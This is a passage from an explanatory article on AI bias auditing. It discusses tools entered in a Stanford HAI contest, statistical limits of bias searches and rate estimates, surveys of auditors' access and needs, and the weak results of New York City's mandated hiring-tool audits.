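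A housing lawyer, for instance, might enter "renting an apartment" with "Muslims" and "Christians". The lawyer might reject early examples that ask about mosques and keep those that ask for an assessment of a tenant's application. The next round would contain more applications, perhaps with details the lawyer had not thought of, such as a guarantor who lives abroad. The lawyer contributes knowledge of what the law covers and needs no programming skills.

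The team does not appear to have published a paper, a public demo or any results. No published figures therefore support the claims in the contest description, including that the tool explores discrimination "exhaustively".

Better evidence supports the general approach. In a user study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people worked with a language model to search for failures in GPT-3 and Microsoft's sentiment service. They efficiently found varied failures, including misinformation and unfair treatment of groups.

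### Why a search cannot show how common bias is

A search of this kind can prove that cases of discrimination exist, but not how common they are, because the tool looks for bad cases and the auditor steers it toward more of them. Forty striking examples could come from a model that discriminates in one conversation in ten or one in a million. The patterns in the tool's summary also depend on which examples the auditor keeps. If the lawyer keeps mostly examples about Muslims, the tool will find more of those, whether or not the model treats Muslims worst.

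When a model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently, the cause may be chance rather than bias. Suppose a model rejects 10 percent of rental applications at random, whatever the applicant's religion. It will reject the Muslim applicant and accept the otherwise identical Christian in 9 percent of pairs (0.1 × 0.9). A search through 1,000 pairs would turn up about 90 such cases, and about 90 in the other direction that an auditor looking for anti-Muslim bias might never see. The auditor can rule out chance by running each suspicious pair many times. If the model rejects the Muslim applicant in 18 of 20 runs and the Christian in 2 of 20, chance is not a plausible explanation.

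To estimate a rate, an auditor has to choose prompts without regard to how the model answers them. The finalist CounterGen offered one way to do this by taking text from the user's own application and varying the protected trait, so the results could describe the cases a model actually handled.

### Audits that estimate how often bias occurs

LLMCert-B, a method that Chaudhary and colleagues published in 2025, draws sets of paired prompts at random from a defined collection and calculates upper and lower bounds on how often the model's answers are unbiased. If 30 of 300 random pairs show bias, the true rate for that collection is probably between about 7 and 14 percent. If none do, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. An auditor could not draw either conclusion with Ceteris Paribus. The bounds hold only for the collection the prompts came from, so bounds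 from a collection of insults and stereotypes wouldn't cover rental applications.

Random sampling can take many queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) proposes using fewer by choosing each query for what it will add to the estimate.

These audits now often study hiring because it offers real documents and a clear decision. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied the method of the old résumé experiments to language models. They took applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district, changed details such as the name to suggest a different race or gender, and asked several models to assess the candidates. They found moderate differences by race and gender, most of which persisted when they varied the documents or the wording of the instructions. They also noted that regulations and the research literature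 gave little guidance on how to do such an audit.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Anthropic's study of Claude 2, is closer to Ceteris Paribus in that a language model wrote the test prompts. The prompts covered a wide range of decisions about people, and the researchers varied the age, race and gender of the person in each. Because they kept all the prompts instead of searching for the worst ones, they could report average differences between groups. The study was not a third-party audit, since Anthropic was testing its own model.

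Small choices in an audit's design can produce a false result. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) found that gender and ethnicity could influence which of two candidates a model chose, but so could the order in which the prompt listed them. If a model picks the first candidate 60 percent of the time regardless of gender, an auditor who always lists the man first will report a 60–40 preference for men. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels out the effect of position but doubles the number of queries.

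An estimated rate also applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. An auditor who saved 300 random pairs and reran them every week, as AuditBot did with film reviews, would have a good chance of noticing when a model's treatment of a group had changed substantially. The auditor would need to record every answer, because a gain for one group could hide a loss for another in the total.

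## What did the contest show about the state of AI auditing?

The contest showed that by 2023 people could build many kinds of bias test but had little to help an auditor get access to a closed system or get its owner to fix a fault. This conclusion comes from looking at the 19 finalists together. Stanford never published one like it, but research on auditors and their tools largely supports it.

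### What the organizers said

In Stanford HAI's launch announcement, Schaake and Clark said AI was hard to audit because of closed systems and because the standard depends on the setting, since a medical algorithm needs far more scrutiny than one that generates music. Better testing tools don't remove either problem, but a prize could pay for them.

The jury explained its awards in one sentence. According to Stanford HAI, it wanted to "highlight the unique characteristics of the projects that stood out". This explanation covers only four entries and doesn't assess the field as a whole.

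Schaake moderated the first of the showcase's two panels. Rumman Chowdhury, who had directed machine-learning ethics at Twitter, moderated the second, an hour-long discussion of "Best Practices and Lessons Learned". Stanford HAI lists four speakers for it: the jurors Gupta and Isaac, the adviser Hadfield, and Danaë Metaxa of the End-User Audits team. All four had judged, advised or won the contest, and none was a regulator or journalist, the groups the tools were meant for. Stanford linked to a recording but does not appear to have published a written summary, so the entries are better evidence of the state of AI auditing.

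### What the finalists could and couldn't do

The 19 finalists fall into six rough groups.

| What the entry does | Finalists |
|---|---|
| Runs a fixed set of tests | AuditBot, HateCheck |
| Provides a general toolkit for checking data or predictions | Credo AI, FairnessLab, IBM Research, KiTE, Meerkat, University of Leeds, Zeno |
| Looks for bias in language models | Ceteris Paribus, CounterGen, FRAME, LUCID, Tobias |
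| Looks for bias in image systems | FACIA, a Stanford project on vision models |
| Collects the judgments of ordinary users | Crowd-Audit, End-User Audits |
| Puts test results before a panel of experts | Algorithm Audit |

Judging by the entrants' summaries on Stanford HAI's list, none of the 19 entries would give an auditor access to a system whose owner keeps it closed. IBM's platform produces reports for certifiers and regulators, and Credo AI's applies standard sets of checks called "policy packs", but both need the developer's cooperation.

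Three entries offer ways to repair a model. CounterGen edits a language model's internals, KiTE adjusts a model's predictions, and the Stanford vision project tries to correct the errors it finds, such as a lipstick detector that has learned to detect women instead. Only someone who controls the model can use these repairs. A journalist who found the same fault in a commercial service would have to persuade the company to act.

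Limited access to AI systems probably influenced what the teams chose to test. Crowd-Audit, like HateCheck and IndieLabel, tested Perspective, which was free and open to outsiders. Credo AI repeated ProPublica's COMPAS audit, and the KiTE team tested a model they had built from COMPAS data, seven years after ProPublica's report.

LUCID and Tobias use Perspective as a measuring tool. LUCID takes a user's sentence, changes the words that indicate race, gender, religion or nationality, and scores each version with Perspective. It also uses GPT-3 to continue each version. Tobias prompts a language model about many groups, scores the replies with Perspective and another classifier, Detoxify, and compares each group's score with a baseline.

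Perspective's errors on harmless sentences about such groups create a problem for both tools. If a language model wrote equally friendly paragraphs about gay people and about cyclists, but Perspective gave the ones about gay people higher toxicity scores, Tobias would report the difference as bias in the language model. An auditor could check for this by having people rate a sample of the paragraphs without seeing Perspective's scores.

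FACIA has a similar weakness. It prompts an image generator for pictures of people with various jobs and character traits, then tests whether skin lightness and gender vary with the job's income or with how flattering the trait is. But a program predicts the gender of each face, and its mistakes affect the result.

The finalists are not a fair sample of AI auditing. The contest asked for tools, so it would not have drawn policy work such as a draft law on access to data. Stanford teams also led five of the 19 entries, including two of the four winners.

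### Two audits that found no serious fault

The Leeds team tried its tool on the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which British hospitals use to help patients decide about surgery and to allocate critical-care beds. SORT takes seven inputs, including the clinician's judgment of the risk, and estimates the patient's chance of dying within 30 days. The team found SORT fair to men and women by statistical parity, which means both groups are equally likely to get a positive result.

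A finding that a tool satisfies statistical parity is limited. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women have surgery, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women die. A tool labels 40 people of each sex as high risk, so it satisfies statistical parity, and everyone who dies is among those labeled. But a "high risk" man has a 75 percent chance of dying, and a "high risk" woman has a 25 percent chance. A doctor who treated the two labels alike would make a serious mistake. The Leeds tool lets users allow for expected differences between groups, and FairnessLab, from Zurich, helps them choose a measure of fairness that suits the case. With either tool, someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable.

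The NGO Algorithm Audit made that decision a separate step. Its software groups similar cases and looks for groups that a system treats differently, without being told in advance which groups to compare. The NGO ran it on a disinformation classifier based on BERT and put the resulting questions to four academics and two civil society organizations. They judged the risk of indirect discrimination to be low and the differences in treatment justifiable, provided certain conditions were met.

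This entry was the only finalist built around a formal judgment by people other than the tester. The method is slower than an automatic score and depends on who sits on the panel, but the panel gives reasons that a company or a court can dispute. Both cases show that an audit can be useful without exposing a scandal. A hospital that relies on SORT has good reason to want a favorable result, as long as it knows what the test measured.

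### What auditors say they lack

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, including contest juror Deborah Raji, catalogued 390 auditing tools and sorted them by the stage of an audit they serve. They searched for tools from August 2022 to September 2023, roughly the period of the contest. They also interviewed 35 people at 24 organizations who build or use such tools.

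| Stage | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analyzing a system's performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Advocating for change | 13 |
| Getting data through the system's owner | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. A table in the paper gives slightly higher counts, but in both sets, tools for standards and performance far outnumber the rest. The largest category is also less useful than its size suggests, because 75 of its entries are statements of principle or similar documents and only 8 percent include any code or data.

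The interviews also suggest a shortage of tools. One auditor from civil society said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." The small number of tools doesn't prove a shortage by itself, since a campaigner may need a lawyer more than software. The interviewees came largely from the researchers' own networks, and nearly all the tools are in English, so the study may miss different problems elsewhere.

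*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), an earlier study that Raji also co-wrote, surveyed 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the audited organization to fix problems by a set date, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before launch. Fewer lacked access to the system's outputs (17) or its technical inputs (15). Four in five auditors had recommended changes that were never made.

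Access depended on who the auditor worked for. None of the 11 in-house auditors reported lacking necessary access, while 7 of the 12 hired contractors and 8 of the 16 third-party auditors did, though these groups are very small. But the auditors with the best access often cannot publish. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only four linked to any results, and several said that client confidentiality prevented it.

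The hiring-software company HireVue required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read a contractor's audit report. Its competitor pymetrics published an audit and marketed it as "third-party," although the company had funded it and its employees had co-written it. Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

### Would better tools or better access help more?

The best argument for tools is that outsiders can use them without anyone's permission. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap" because the auditor sees little of what is going on, and that a system's outputs are what affect people. An auditor who has to explain a study in advance to get access may also tip off the company. Lathia had a similar fear that a company could recognize his test data. Tools can also make audits cheaper, and auditors in the 2022 survey ranked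 cost and companies' unwillingness as their two biggest barriers.

In the same survey, 38 percent of the auditors used none of the ready-made tools they were asked about, and only 7 percent used a standardized framework and set of tools, so they might ignore another general toolkit too. The journalist complained that programs that collect data from websites "break all the time" and need constant repair. Paying to maintain such programs might help outside auditors more than awarding a prize for a new one.

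Auditors can face account bans and legal risk even when their tools work. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. American auditors also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that companies can invoke when someone breaks a website's terms of service. A federal court has ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination doesn't violate the law, but the journalist still needed extensive legal help to launch a single tool.

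Some faults are also very hard to trace from outside. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give the hypothetical example of a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report. Each part might pass a test on its own. An outsider could show that the chatbot overreacts, but finding out why would take records from several companies, and often none of them can see the whole chain.

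Raji wanted much more than tools. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes her plan for a national system for reporting AI incidents, a board to certify auditors and set standards, and a legal right for certified auditors to get data through a regulator. Respondents to her 2022 survey agreed with only part of this. Ninety-five percent wanted the law to require audits, though many stood to gain from such a law. Respondents also gave incident reporting a high priority but ranked accrediting auditors near the bottom. Some feared that accreditation would become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups, who have done some of the most influential audits.

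### What happened when a city required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

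For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, including Metaxa from the contest's panel on lessons learned, spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries because the city kept no public register. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although by an industry estimate more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants.

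The low number doesn't prove that employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) noted that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law.

Just over half of the 116 audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The others are hard to interpret, because 83 percent of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 50 women applied without stating their sex. If none of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.27, and their impact ratio 0.53. If all of them advanced, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6, and the ratio 1.2. Women could therefore face serious discrimination or have an advantage even though the published ratio is 0.8.

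Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

Some audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The law also allows test data when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no case where it had published a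 failure.

In early 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under New York City's AI hiring law. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on compliance.

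The responsible city agency has since gained money, staff and a new research division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, WilmerHale. More staff could improve how the agency handles complaints, but wouldn't fill in the missing data or narrow employers' discretion over which tools count.

### Who gets to look inside

Discussion at Stanford has also moved toward the conditions auditors work under. At an October 2024 workshop that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped organize, Chowdhury called for more legal protection for outside evaluators, Stanford HAI reports. Software-security testers already have some. She warned that AI is harder to test than ordinary software because its behavior is probabilistic and the causes of harm are difficult to identify. Princeton CITP lists Raji among the speakers on how to design outside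 evaluations. The program of a 2025 Stanford conference included a session on which rules and other measures would help organizations adopt accountability tools.

Miranda Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* classifies audits by their scope and the auditor's independence. AuditBot was independent of Google but covered one narrow task. Auditors with broader questions about a developer usually need the developer's help, which makes full independence harder.
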